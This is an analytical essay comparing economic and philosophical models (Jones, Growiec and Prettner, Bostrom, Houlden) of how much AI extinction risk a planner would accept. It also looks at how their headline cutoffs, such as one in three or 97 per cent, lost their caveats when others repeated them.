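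When γ = 2, yearly welfare has a ceiling of 7, which has a present value of 7/0.02 = 350, where 0.02 is the discount rate minus the birth rate plus the death rate. People fall short of the ceiling because their consumption is finite. With ordinary growth the shortfall is worth 25, so welfare without AI is 325. If AI raises growth to 10 per cent, the shortfall shrinks to about 8 and welfare rises to about 342. The cutoff is then 1 − 325/342, or 4.9 per cent. A "singularity", in which consumption becomes infinite at once, would remove the shortfall, but the cutoff would still be only 25/350, or 7.1 per cent.

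Jones also considers an AI that cures diseases and halves the death rate, so that people live to 200 on average. These are his cutoffs:

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth, deaths halved | Singularity | Singularity, deaths halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log) | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With γ = 2 and 10 per cent growth, halving the death rate raises the cutoff from 4.9 to 29 per cent. Jones explains that extra consumption runs into the ceiling on welfare, whereas extra years of life are in the same units as the years that extinction would destroy. In the arithmetic, the 0.02 becomes 0.015, which raises the value of the ceiling from 350 to about 467. Growth contributes very little, since the cutoff would still be about 26 per cent if AI halved the death rate and left growth at 2 per cent.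 The 29 per cent therefore depends largely on a forecast about medicine, and Jones offers no evidence for the size of that improvement beyond the thought that an AI able to transform growth would surely transform health too.

Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster for ever, and the planner values the additional people as well as the longer lives. A blog post, *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, recalculated the cutoff with faster population growth and several ways of valuing a larger population, and got results from 8 to 52 per cent.

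The highest cutoffs come from giving more weight to the future. Jones lowers the discount rate to 0.45 percentage points below the birth rate. If AI doesn't affect mortality, the cutoff for a singularity at γ = 2 drops from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent, because extinction destroys a more valuable future. If AI halves mortality, the cutoff rises to 91 per cent.

The result depends mostly on the 0.45. Without AI, subtracting it from a death rate of 1 per cent gives an effective discount rate of 0.55 per cent. With AI, the death rate falls to 0.5 per cent and the effective discount rate to 0.05 per cent. That is one-eleventh of the rate without AI, so the future with AI counts for about eleven times as much, and a planner will accept roughly a ten-in-eleven chance of losing it. Jones picked 0.45 to keep the totals finite. The same equation gives a cutoff of 84 per cent at 0.40 and 98 per cent at 0.49.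 A cutoff above 90 per cent is therefore a sign that the sums are close to becoming infinite, and it would be a poor guide to how much danger a patient society should tolerate.

Jones anticipated an objection to the ever-growing population and gave a simpler example in which a fixed number of people are born each year, the planner doesn't discount the future, and AI doubles the length of every life. Total welfare doubles, so the planner still accepts a large risk of extinction, though only up to 50 per cent rather than 90.

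### A false measurement or an honest demonstration?

In the first model's results, Jones reports that consumption grows by a factor of 54.60, which a critic could call false precision because he invented one of the inputs. He also rounds $250,000 divided by $40,000 from 6.25 to 6. With 6.25, consumption rises 43-fold and the accepted risk is 31 per cent, so the decimals in 54.60 come from the algebra and carry no information about AI.

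But the charge of false precision depends on what Jones claims about the number, and he mostly describes how it changes with the model's parameters. He writes in the introduction that his goal is "not to provide an exact answer", and that the answer depends on parameters nobody can measure precisely. His first two "key points" are that the result is very sensitive to δ and to γ. He repeats in the conclusion that he isn't offering a sharp answer on whether to shut AI down, and SIEPR reports his caution that none of the results are predictive or prescriptive. This is close to the layered reporting that Manski recommends.

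Jones also gives a reason to distrust log utility, the assumption behind his most famous figure, 33 per cent. Log utility implies that a singularity is worth any risk short of certain extinction, which he calls "unappealing", and he notes that a large literature in economics concentrates on γ above 1. That doesn't refute log utility for smaller gains, but it makes it hard to present the 33 per cent as his considered advice.

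The equations give results that few people would find without them, such as the reversal in which a safer AI leads to a larger total risk, and the ceiling of 5.4 per cent at γ = 2. The main lesson about γ doesn't need equations, since anyone could say in words that people who care less about extra riches should take fewer risks to get them. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* also defends explicit models, on the grounds that they let people find out which uncertainties matter and reject approaches that are too sensitive to their inputs.

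The paper, then, is a fair demonstration of sensitivity, and the false precision begins when people repeat the one-in-three figure without its conditions. In a passage quoted in *Chameleon Models and Their Dangers* (Foss, 2014), the Stanford finance scholar Paul Pfleiderer observes that "Q shows that X" is shorthand for saying that X follows from certain assumptions, and that people then start to treat X as plausible in the real world. *Chameleons* (Pfleiderer, 2020) applies the name to models with dubious assumptions whose conclusions people apply uncritically to the economy. By that definition, a careful author can still produce a chameleon, because it depends on how readers use the result.

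Jones's own summaries leave out some of the conditions. The slides for *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) describe AI as a one-time gamble and give the finding for log utility as "Willing to take a 33% risk!" That figure comes from the first model, which uses a made-up danger of 1 per cent a year. The one-time gamble belongs to the second model, where the nearest figure is 35 per cent. The slides also put the cutoff at "2% or less" when γ is 2 or 3, although the paper has 4 to 5 per cent for γ = 2. These are small slips in a talk about something else, and the slides keep the contrast between log utility and higher risk aversion. But an audience that saw only the slides would not learn that doubling the yearly danger takes the first model's answer from 33 per cent to zero.

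### What the sensitivity analysis leaves fixed

Jones's spread of results covers only the assumptions he chose to vary, which are δ, γ, mortality and discounting, though readers could mistake it for the full range of reasonable answers. His planner regards the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, or 800 million of the eight billion people alive, as exactly as bad as a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies. Jones acknowledges that many people would not treat the two alike, and that their view could lead to lower cutoffs.

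Jones also leaves out spending on safety and the option of waiting until the danger is smaller. Houlden (2024) extended Jones's model to include an optional six-month pause that cuts a 1 per cent yearly risk by a twentieth or a tenth. The pause could lower total welfare by around 0.4 per cent or raise it by as much as 3.27 per cent, depending largely on γ and the discount rate. Houlden cautions against taking these results too literally.

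Another of Houlden's changes lowers the one-in-three figure. In the first model, growth stops for ever when the planner switches the AI off. Houlden let the economy grow by 2 per cent a year without AI and spread the danger over time. With almost-log utility and Jones's other numbers, the best length of time to use AI fell from 37 years to 15, which cuts the total risk of extinction from about 31 to 14 per cent. Houlden calls the effect of ordinary growth fairly modest across all the cases he tried, but it is largest in the well-known case that produced the one-in-three figure.

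Jones described growth of 10 per cent as giving AI the benefit of the doubt, and his later work makes that figure look even more generous. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that the tasks people still have to do will act as weak links, which will delay the large gains from automation but may bring the dangers forward, since an attacker needs to break only one link. In a podcast interview that McDowell (2026) introduces, Jones says that growth reaches 30 per cent a year or more in many of his new simulations but barely shows up for about 75 years. If the danger is 1 per cent a year, the planner in his first model switches the AI on only if growth is above 6 per cent.

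## Why do similar models accept anything from almost no risk to 97 per cent?

Other writers have since modelled Jones's choice, or one close to it. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner ask how much risk of extinction a planner would accept in exchange for much faster growth, and how much the planner would pay to remove that risk. Houlden adds ordinary growth and pauses to Jones's first model. In the paper behind his 2025 slides, Jones assumes that AI is coming and works out how much to spend on making it safer. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) leaves out money and asks when launching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would lengthen the lives of those already alive.

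| Work | Question | Key assumption | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, *The AI Dilemma* | What one-off risk is worth taking for 10% growth? | γ = 2, and a year of life is worth six years of consumption | 4.9% |
| Houlden | How long should the AI run? | The economy also grows by 2% a year without AI | 15 years instead of 37 |
| *The Economics of p(doom)* | What one-off risk is worth taking for 30% growth? | γ = 1.5, and a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption | 0.28% |
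| *The Economics of p(doom)* | What would the planner pay to remove a 10% risk? | Log utility, and the payment removes the whole risk | 87.5% of consumption, every year |
| Jones | What should society spend on reducing the risk? | Spending may not work, and future generations count for nothing | 8.1% of GDP a year on average, but nothing in a third of simulations |
| Bostrom | Launch now or never? | Success gives people 1,400 more years instead of 40 | 97% |
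| Bostrom | Launch now or never? | Success gives people 60 more years instead of 40 | 33% |

Jones's two papers are consistent, because a planner can accept a 4.9 per cent risk to get the benefits of AI and still spend money to reduce it. The cutoffs of 0.28, 4.9 and 97 per cent are harder to reconcile.

### Forty years or fourteen hundred

World life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30, so Bostrom gives the average person 40 more years. He supposes that a successful superintelligence would reverse ageing and hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. That risk is about 0.07 per cent a year, which implies a life expectancy of 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If x is the chance that launching kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when:

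(1 − x) × 1400 > 40

This holds whenever x is below 97 per cent. The exact number of years matters little, since 400 years would still give a cutoff of 90 per cent. But if AI adds only 20 years, the comparison is between 60 years and 40, and the cutoff falls to 33 per cent. The 97 per cent figure therefore depends on a forecast that medicine will nearly abolish ageing. Jones's cutoffs rose sharply for the same reason when he assumed AI would halve the death rate.

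Bostrom allows for risk aversion, but he applies it to years of life instead of money and sets γ at 0.26, a typical value in health economics. Someone with that γ would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once, as Bostrom thinks most people would. But they would take the gamble if the chance of death were below 40 per cent, which is still very bold.

Discounting makes a bigger difference. At 3 per cent a year, 40 expected years count as about 18 and 1,400 count as only 33, so the cutoff drops from 97 to 44 per cent.

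### What waiting is worth

The 97 per cent cutoff compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom's later models allow a delay, during which safety work shrinks the risk by a steady fraction each year while about 2.5 per cent of people die of other causes. His solution for the best launch date can be rearranged into a rule: launch as soon as the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + ρ + r)

Here m₀ is today's yearly death rate (1/40), m₁ is the death rate after a successful launch (1/1400), ρ is the discount rate and r is the rate at which safety work shrinks the risk. These are the results for several speeds of progress:

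| Yearly fall in the risk | Highest risk for launching at once | The same with 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 44% |
| 1% | 69% | 37% |
| 10% | 19% | 15% |
| 50% | 3% | 3% |

A person could accept everything Bostrom assumes about long lives, expect safety work to cut the risk by 10 per cent a year, and still refuse to launch at any risk above 19 per cent. The waits are mostly short. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the best delay is about eight months, or 2.6 years with discounting. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, the best delay is about nine years without discounting. The waits are longest when progress is neither very slow nor very fast, because very slow progress makes waiting pointless and very fast progress soon makes further waiting unnecessary.

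Bostrom also lets life after a successful launch be better as well as longer. With discounting and 10 per cent progress, doubling the quality of life raises the launch threshold from 15 to 25 per cent. The threshold can't exceed 34 per cent, however good the new life is, because a person has to survive the launch to enjoy it.

In a more detailed version, safety progress is fastest just after developers have a finished system to study. The best plan is then often to hurry towards that point and pause for months or a few years before deployment, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds safety tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its risk. A system with a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone would pass such a test four times out of five, so the tests mainly catch very dangerous systems. Testing replaces a fixed launch date with a policy of launching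 early if the results are good and waiting if they are bad.

All of this assumes that somebody can choose the launch date. Bostrom lists many ways a real pause could go wrong, such as by driving the work into secrecy or becoming a permanent ban, and he says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

Houlden reached a similar result using Jones's approach. In one case the optimal pause lasts five years and lowers the yearly danger from 1 to 0.6 per cent. In another it lasts 13 years and lowers the danger to 0.27 per cent. The planner then runs the safer AI for longer, which offsets part of the reduction in risk. A pause was worthwhile only if safety improved quickly and either γ or the discount rate was low. In August 2025 Houlden reported a coding error in these results, and his corrected code found pauses that the original table had missed. Someone relying on the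 first version could have concluded that pausing was a mistake in cases where it was the best choice.

Most of these models also assume that a world without advanced AI is safe. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) drops that assumption. If dangerous technology already exists, faster growth can bring protective inventions sooner, and it makes people richer and so more willing to pay for safety. The growth rate that minimises the risk is then usually above zero. Below that rate, faster growth raises both consumption and the chance of survival, so there is no trade-off from which to calculate a cutoff.

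### What a year of life is worth

At a discount rate of 3 per cent and growth of 30 per cent, the risk that Growiec and Prettner's planner accepts depends heavily on γ. At γ = 0.7 the planner accepts any risk short of certain extinction. The highest risk it accepts is 45 per cent at γ = 1, 0.28 per cent at γ = 1.5 and about 0.001 per cent at γ = 2. Growiec and Prettner regard 1.5 as realistic and conclude that the planner would nearly always refuse AI unless it was almost completely safe.

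But Jones's cutoff at γ = 2 was 4.9 per cent, more than 4,000 times as high, even though Jones assumed slower growth from AI. Risk aversion can't explain this gap, since γ is the same in both cases. The main cause is a less visible assumption about how poor a person would have to be before life was worth no more than death. Growiec and Prettner put that point at a minimum subsistence level and measure today's consumption as a multiple of it. Their published cutoffs imply a multiple of about 47,000. An American who consumes $47,000 a year would therefore have to fall to one dollar a year to reach subsistence.

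On that scale, unlimited riches would add almost nothing to what people already get from consumption today. A year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption at γ = 1.5, and about 47,000 years at γ = 2. Jones's figure is six. If we put Jones's figure into Growiec and Prettner's equations and keep growth, discounting and γ the same, the cutoff rises from 0.28 to 16 per cent at γ = 1.5, and from 0.001 to 8 per cent at γ = 2. At γ = 1 the two scales are much closer, and the cutoff rises only from 45 to 59 per cent.

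The claim that a realistic planner would accept almost no risk therefore depends on a value of life far above anything economists have measured. A planner with Jones's value would still reject a one-in-five risk but would accept a risk of one in a hundred. Growiec and Prettner warn that nobody knows whether the γ that describes people's saving also describes their attitude to extinction, and ask readers to treat the results with caution.

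Intuition is little help in checking such numbers. One passage of the paper mistakenly gives the cutoff as 0.0028 per cent, a hundredth of the 0.28 per cent in the table and the later discussion. The planner who refuses a 0.3 per cent risk of extinction today would also accept certain extinction in 196 years. These choices are consistent because, at a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, a loss 196 years away counts for 0.28 per cent of the same loss now. Anyone who finds it absurd to accept certain extinction in 196 years has a reason to distrust the discount rate behind the refusal today.

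### Paying to reduce the risk

With log utility, Growiec and Prettner's planner would give up 87.5 per cent of consumption every year, for ever, to remove a 10 per cent chance of immediate extinction. Consumption in their model grows by 30 per cent a year, so even after this sacrifice people would be back at today's level in about seven years. To remove a 1 per cent immediate risk and a further 1 per cent risk after 50 years, the planner would give up a quarter of consumption. Growiec and Prettner compare these sums with actual spending on AI safety, which is close to zero as a share of world output, and call the underinvestment colossal.

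However, people may be willing to pay for a reduction in risk that spending can't achieve, and Jones allows for this in his model. His central case assumes a 1 per cent risk of extinction over the next ten years. Money can remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. He values a life at $10 million today, which comes to about 120 years of consumption after he allows for ageing and discounting over the decade. Removing half of the 1 per cent risk is therefore worth 0.6 of a year's income.

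In an approximate form of Jones's equations, spending is worthwhile if the product of three numbers is more than 1: this 0.6, the number of years, and the share of removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate. In the central case the product is 0.6 × 10 × 0.5, or 3, and the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years. That lowers the risk of extinction from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. If spending is a fifth as effective, the product falls to 0.6 and the best policy is to spend nothing.

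Nobody has data on how much extinction risk a dollar removes, so Jones drew the inputs at random from wide ranges. The risk could be anywhere from 0 to 2 per cent, for example, and the removable share from none to all. Over 10 million simulations, the best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent of GDP in 65.1 per cent of the runs and zero in 33.1 per cent. These percentages are exact because he ran so many simulations, but they describe only the ranges he picked. When he let the risk go as high as 10 per cent, the average rose to 20.7 per cent of GDP and the share of runs with no spending fell to 12.8 per cent.

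Jones also points to the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP when faced with a death rate of about 0.3 per cent. In *Existential AI risk*, her discussion of his paper, the economist Judith Chevalier (2025) agrees that society should invest significantly but doubts both this comparison and the use of the value of a statistical life. People who stayed at home during the pandemic mostly protected themselves, whereas a country that prevents extinction also protects everyone else, who pay nothing. She also points out that Jones has to assume that extinction is exactly as bad as all the individual deaths added together.

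Chevalier tests the assumption on asteroids. By her rough estimate, the United States spent at most $3 billion to reduce the ten-year chance of an asteroid wiping out its population by 1.2 in 100,000. That saves about 4,000 lives in expectation at roughly $750,000 each, a tenth of the $7.5 million at which Jones values a life ten years from now. Europe spends about half as much per person, and other countries spend hardly anything. Yet 60 per cent of Americans in a 2023 survey wanted asteroid defence to be NASA's highest priority.

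Low spending on asteroid defence is weak evidence about how much avoiding extinction is worth. People may care less about extinction than about separate deaths, but spending may also be low because they misjudge tiny probabilities or because governments are waiting for one another to pay. Growiec and Prettner cite evolutionary reasons to expect the opposite attitude, a stronger aversion to risks that strike everybody at once. The asteroid case is better evidence about politics, because it shows that a government can spend far less than the standard value of life implies, even on a danger that voters want it to deal with.

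### Whose lives count

The 97 per cent figure depends as much on Bostrom's decision to count only people who are already alive as it does on the 1,400 years. Everyone alive today will die without a breakthrough, so they have little to lose. If the planner counts future people too, and the population stays the same size with or without AI, longer lives add nothing to the total years lived, because one very long life replaces many shorter ones. If years of life are all that matters, the planner should then accept no risk at all. In 2003, Bostrom made the related argument that very long delays could be best for all possible generations if they made extinction less likely. He hasn't necessarily changed his mind, since he leaves that perspective for later work.

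Counting more people can make a planner more cautious or less. When Jones includes future generations equal in number to the present one, the best spending in his central case rises from 15.8 to 29.5 per cent of GDP. But if AI also makes the population grow faster, the additional people become a reason to accept more risk. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* shows that the size of this effect depends on how the planner values additional people. When AI raises population growth from 1 to 2 per cent a year, the cutoff is 52 per cent if every additional person counts equally, 36 per cent if welfare rises with the logarithm of population, and 8 per cent if the value of each additional person falls faster still.

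The best launch date differs even among people alive today. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off usually favours an earlier launch, because the old and the sick have less time to wait and people with miserable lives have less to lose. The young and comfortable should want more delay. An average of 40 remaining years hides this conflict, as Jones's single γ hid the one between rich and poor.

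### Auditing the assumptions

All these authors varied their inputs, yet readers could easily miss the assumptions that matter most. Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues (2013), in *What do I make of your latinorum?*, argue that sensitivity analysis alone can't ensure the quality of a model that governments will use. They propose sensitivity auditing, which examines the whole process that produced the number, includes people from outside the modeller's field and requires value judgements to be explicit. Saltelli and Funtowicz (2014) set out seven rules for such audits. Lo Piano and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitivity auditing*, point out that a modeller also has to decide which inputs to treat as uncertain and over what range, so a sensitivity analysis contains judgements of its own.

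Growiec and Prettner's tables vary growth, discounting and γ, but not the level of consumption at which life loses its value, so they can't show that this level accounts for most of the difference between 0.28 and 16 per cent. Bostrom varies nearly all his assumptions, but he doesn't vary whose lives count.

A model's structure needs as much scrutiny as its inputs. Growiec and Prettner split p(doom) into four uncertain steps: whether AI that can do all human work arrives, whether it takes control, whether its goals are wrong from the start, and whether good goals later fail. Setting all four probabilities at 50 per cent, which they call "radically agnostic", gives a p(doom) of 19 per cent. Without the last step, the same probabilities would give 12.5 per cent. They present the numbers only as illustrations, but 19 per cent can look like an estimate when it is a result of how many steps they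 chose.

An auditor would also question the models' assumption that a planner makes the decision. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders or heads of AI companies to decide instead, and these people may be much more willing to gamble than the public.

### Is the disagreement a failure?

Before most of these models existed, the economist Tyler Cowen complained that people had worried about AI and extinction for 20 years without producing a single model. *A Basic Economics-Style Model of AI Existential Risk* quotes his invitation to "show us your models" so that others could debate the assumptions. By that standard, wide disagreement between models is useful, because readers can trace it to particular assumptions. Most of the gap between Growiec and Prettner's cutoff and Jones's, for example, comes from the different values they place on a year of life, and readers can debate which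 value is more believable. Without equations, a writer who called almost any risk intolerable and one who called large risks acceptable could argue for years before they identified that difference.

Some of the spread arises because the models were built to answer different questions. Bostrom's 97 per cent concerns years of life for people now living, while Growiec and Prettner's 0.28 per cent concerns consumption, so they could both be correct.

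The cutoffs vary too widely for any single one to be a credible measure of how much danger society should accept. Someone who wants a high or a low figure can find a respectable model that produces it, and no observation will prove the choice wrong. Comparisons within one model are more reliable. In Bostrom's model, the chance to wait for better safety work lowers the acceptable risk whether people live for 400 years or 1,400, and a reader can check this without believing either number.

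Agreement between the models also deserves some suspicion. Jones concludes that the world spends too little on AI safety, and so do Growiec and Prettner. But they all use a planner who maximises expected welfare, and none of them has evidence of how much safety the money would buy. Their conclusion would be more persuasive if someone had reached it by a different method, or had measured how much safety a given sum has bought so far.

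## Who has cited the tolerable-extinction figures, and for what purpose?

In the introduction to his working paper, Jones writes that, under log utility, large gains in consumption "can be worth gambles that involve a 1-in-3 chance of extinction". He adds later in the paper that he made up the yearly danger of 1 per cent, and that at 2 per cent the planner never switches the AI on. The figure has also appeared in a lecture summary, a university magazine, a talk to public-affairs executives and a short web post, each with a different selection of these conditions.

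### How one in three lost its conditions

Jones lectured at Markus' Academy in May 2023, six months before the working paper came out. The Academy's summary mentions log utility and notes that the result is highly sensitive to risk aversion. But it replaces the 1 per cent risk with the phrase "a high-level parametrization", so a reader can't tell that the risk was a guess. It adds that the planner may refuse the AI if the risk is too high, but leaves out that doubling the guess would be enough to make the planner refuse.

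A year later, Stanford's business school ran an article about the paper, which SIEPR republished. The article mentions log utility, the assumed 1 per cent and the fact that the result collapses if the danger doubles, but it replaces Jones's planner with "people". It reports that he "found that people would accept a substantial chance" of AI ending humanity within 40 years. Jones hadn't surveyed anyone; he had worked out what follows if preferences have a particular shape. He restores that condition in the next paragraph by referring to "people with log preferences in the simple model", but a reader who stops before then could mistake his finding for a survey result.

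The Digital Speaker's *AI*, an undated web post of about a hundred words, refers readers to the Stanford article. It mentions growth of 10 per cent and a danger of 1 per cent a year, then says people might accept a one-in-three risk of an AI apocalypse to become 50 times richer. It omits log utility and the collapse at 2 per cent, both of which were in the Stanford article.

Jones has shortened the result too. In October 2025 he spoke to the board of the Public Affairs Council, an American association for people who manage companies' relations with government. His slides, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Jones 2025), repeat the 33 per cent figure from his talk on safety spending. They again mention log utility, but they omit the assumed annual risk of 1 per cent and the collapse of the result when that risk is 2 per cent.

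| Version | Who takes the gamble | Log utility | 1% a year | Collapse at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones's working paper | "We", meaning the planner | Yes | Yes, "completely made up" | Yes |
| Markus’ Academy | The planner | Yes | No | Only in general terms |
| SIEPR | "People" | Yes | Yes, as an assumption | Yes |
| Jones's slides | Not stated | Yes | No | No |
| The Digital Speaker | "People" | No | Yes | No |

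A magazine writer kept more of the conditions than Jones did on his own slide, so retellings further from the paper did not always drop more of them. Space probably matters more than who is writing. Two retellings for readers who already took extinction seriously had room for the main caveat. In a summary for non-economists, Houlden says that the answer depends mainly on the growth AI brings, the threat it poses and how much people value extra consumption. *chad jones paper modeling ai and x risk vs growth*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns that the results are very sensitive to the utility function and to any increase in lifespan. It describes Jones as calculating a "Faust parameter", the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's name for the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept in exchange for AI.

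### The "acceptable" 97 per cent

Bostrom's own paper makes the 97 per cent figure sound like advice. Its table of cutoffs is headed "Acceptable AI-risk", and the abstract says that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting". The statement that the analysis doesn't by itself imply any policy recommendation comes much later, in a section on how pauses go wrong.

Bostrom posted the paper for online discussion with a preface that the working paper lacks. In it he recommends "not fixating too much on all the specific numbers" and warns that anyone choosing a date would have to consider other important factors. One claim is also weaker in the discussion copy, though both copies are labelled version 1.0. The working paper says it "becomes clear" that developing superintelligence reasonably soon raises our individual life expectancy, while the discussion copy says it "becomes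 plausible".

Short summaries of Bostrom's paper repeated its conclusion more often than its caveats. In February 2026 the economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted the abstract without comment. The abstract mentions a "person-affecting stance" but doesn't explain the term or include the disclaimer about policy. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) called the paper a "mathematical case for cautious acceleration" and a striking evolution in his thinking.

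One commenter found a problem in a footnote, where Bostrom allows that p(doom) could also mean the expected share of humanity that dies at launch. On that reading, a 97 per cent chance of killing everybody is equivalent to killing 97 per cent of people for certain so that the other 3 per cent can live for 1,400 years. The commenter thought nearly everyone would find the second option horrible. Yet the first is worse for anyone who cares even slightly about future generations, because it would probably leave nobody alive to have children.

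Bostrom replied that he did not mean the model to show that a risk of up to 97 per cent is "acceptable", and that saying so could be highly misleading. The model shows only that, under its stated assumptions, launching raises life expectancy at any risk up to that level. It ignores how gains and losses fall on different people, and the possibility that extra years matter less the more of them a person has. He built the later models to address these omissions, and he considers even those very schematic. He also saw a moral difference between killing people by lottery and letting technology advance, even if the outcomes were equal by some measure. The commenter answered that the later models have the same problem with smaller numbers. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and safety work cuts it by 5 per cent a year, the launch in the model still carries a 32 per cent chance of killing everyone.

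Bostrom's reply fairly describes what the calculation can support. It also corrects his own heading, and readers who took "acceptable" at face value had not misread him.

### Häggström's charge and Bostrom's defence

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to the passage in which Bostrom considers only people now alive and leaves future generations for later work. He calls it "a kind of deniability clause". Häggström imagines that if someone called the recommendations reckless, Bostrom could answer that they aren't his, only the result of following one perspective. Häggström admits that this exchange is hypothetical, but he holds Bostrom responsible for choosing what to publish now and what to postpone to a future that may never arrive.

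He also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. He suggests that if you asked an average person what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, they wouldn't say 95 per cent, or even 1 per cent, but would wonder what you had been smoking. He gives no survey evidence for this. The 95 per cent figure is also an extreme case, because in Bostrom's basic timing model, launching immediately at that risk is best only if safety work cuts the danger by less than about 0.06 per cent a year.

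Häggström's greatest fear is that policymakers will take the paper literally, and he writes that the thought of it reaching them "gives me nightmares". He counts Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, as a policymaker in a broad sense, and worries that the paper will encourage him to press on. In a 2016 book, Häggström expressed the same unease about an older claim of Bostrom's, that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times a million lives. Politicians could use that figure to demand almost any sacrifice for safety, just as they could use the new one to defend an enormous gamble for the sake of speed.

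Bostrom responded to similar criticism in the online discussion. He said he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct view, and that he doesn't endorse it all things considered. He thinks it may be part of a better view, or one faction in a "moral parliament" where several ethical theories have votes. Because ethics is complicated, he finds it useful to take one element at a time. When a critic said he should have stated this assumption up front, he asked what could be more up front than the title, which contains the words "existing people". The critic replied that the phrase doesn't convey the assumption, because existing people care about the future too.

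A critic objected that no society should decide this way, and Bostrom replied that societies usually decide on even narrower grounds. He said voters and governments give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now, and relatively little to foreigners alive today. The critic pointed to climate policy and nuclear waste storage, which look decades or centuries ahead. Bostrom agreed that governments follow no single moral theory, but said they spend much more on amenities for present citizens and often leave large debts to later ones. He added that several of his earlier papers had taken the opposite view, counting all future generations, and asked whether critics should condemn those too. Academic philosophers routinely work out what a position implies without holding it, and he thinks this practice is usually healthy.

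This is a good defence of having written the paper, but it doesn't excuse the wording. The abstract and the conclusion both compare superintelligence to surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, in sentences that don't repeat the assumption about whose lives count. The comparison also obscures the question of consent, because a surgical patient normally decides whether to have the operation. But "deniability" suggests an excuse kept ready for critics, and Bostrom stated the limits of his analysis openly in the first version. Nothing Häggström cites shows that Bostrom included them to escape blame.

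### Explanation, criticism and justification

Most people who repeat these figures are explaining a model or criticising it. Some academic papers that cite Jones's article have little to do with extinction, such as one on AI pricing and another on the data economy.

Public examples of a company, lobbyist, legislator or official citing Jones's or Bostrom's cutoff as a reason to run the risk seem to be rare, if there are any. Häggström would have every reason to name one, and he doesn't. Nobody appears to have searched hearings and lobbying filings systematically, and a private briefing may leave no trace, so there could be undocumented cases. Officials have had chances to hear about this work. Jones presented *AI and Economic Growth* to the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, but the invitation isn't evidence that anyone there adopted his cutoff. The idea that these models help reckless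 companies justify the risks they take is still a prediction, and stating it as fact would require an example.

The blogger Nicholas Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, comes close to citing the figures to justify developing AI. He argues that if the only choice is between stopping AI and developing it "even at a substantial risk of human extinction", we should develop it, because everyone alive will otherwise die. He believes that people would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality if offered it. The argument resembles Bostrom's, but Decker cites no model and gives no cutoff. He says that for a utilitarian the answer depends on which parameters you believe.

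Aaronson set his Faust parameter at 2 per cent in 2023, as Häggström (2025) recounts in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*. Below that level, Aaronson would not consider the risk of extinction a good enough reason to halt AI, since so much else threatens humanity and AI might help. His justification for taking the risk rests on personal judgement, and he doesn't claim to have derived it from equations.

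Häggström warns against applying such a number to each new product. If a 2 per cent risk were acceptable for one AI model, it would seem acceptable for the next one and for every competitor's as well. After 35 such releases, humanity would more likely than not be extinct. With Jones's cutoff of 4.9 per cent, which he calculated for a single decision, it would take only 14 releases. A company could therefore quote a cutoff accurately and still misuse it by applying it to the wrong decision. Häggström wants democratic consent, from well-informed voters in elections where AI risk is a central issue. He doesn't ask for each person's consent, because giving everyone a veto would amount to a ban.

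People who want more caution have used numbers more openly. Jones used his 33 per cent as part of a case for spending more on safety when he showed it to the Public Affairs Council, the clearest occasion when the figure reached people who deal with governments for a living. He then asked whether society was massively underinvesting in reducing the risk. He said that $100 billion a year, about a third of 1 per cent of American GDP, was easy to justify, and raised the idea of taxing AI chips to subsidise safety.

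Others argue for caution without setting a tolerable level of risk. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) explains why he agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. He writes that if mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 per cent, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. That is right if he means 0.1 percentage points. If he means a thousandth of the existing risk, and that risk is 10 per cent, the figure is about 800,000. Either figure could support the work, whatever level of risk is tolerable.

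Dave Rollo, writing as a member of the city council of Bloomington, Indiana, lists several experts' p(doom) figures, or probabilities of extinction, in *Growth Mania and the AI Extinction Threat*. The article doesn't explain how any of the experts arrived at their figures, and it mentions neither Jones's cutoff nor Bostrom's. In June 2026 Bloomington became the first city to pass a resolution in favour of a moratorium on artificial general intelligence, AI that would match people at all mental tasks.

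| Person | Probability of extinction, as Rollo gives it |
|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | Near zero |
| Dario Amodei | 10–25% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–50% |
| Yoshua Bengio | 20% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy | Over 95% |

### Ten per cent in September 2026

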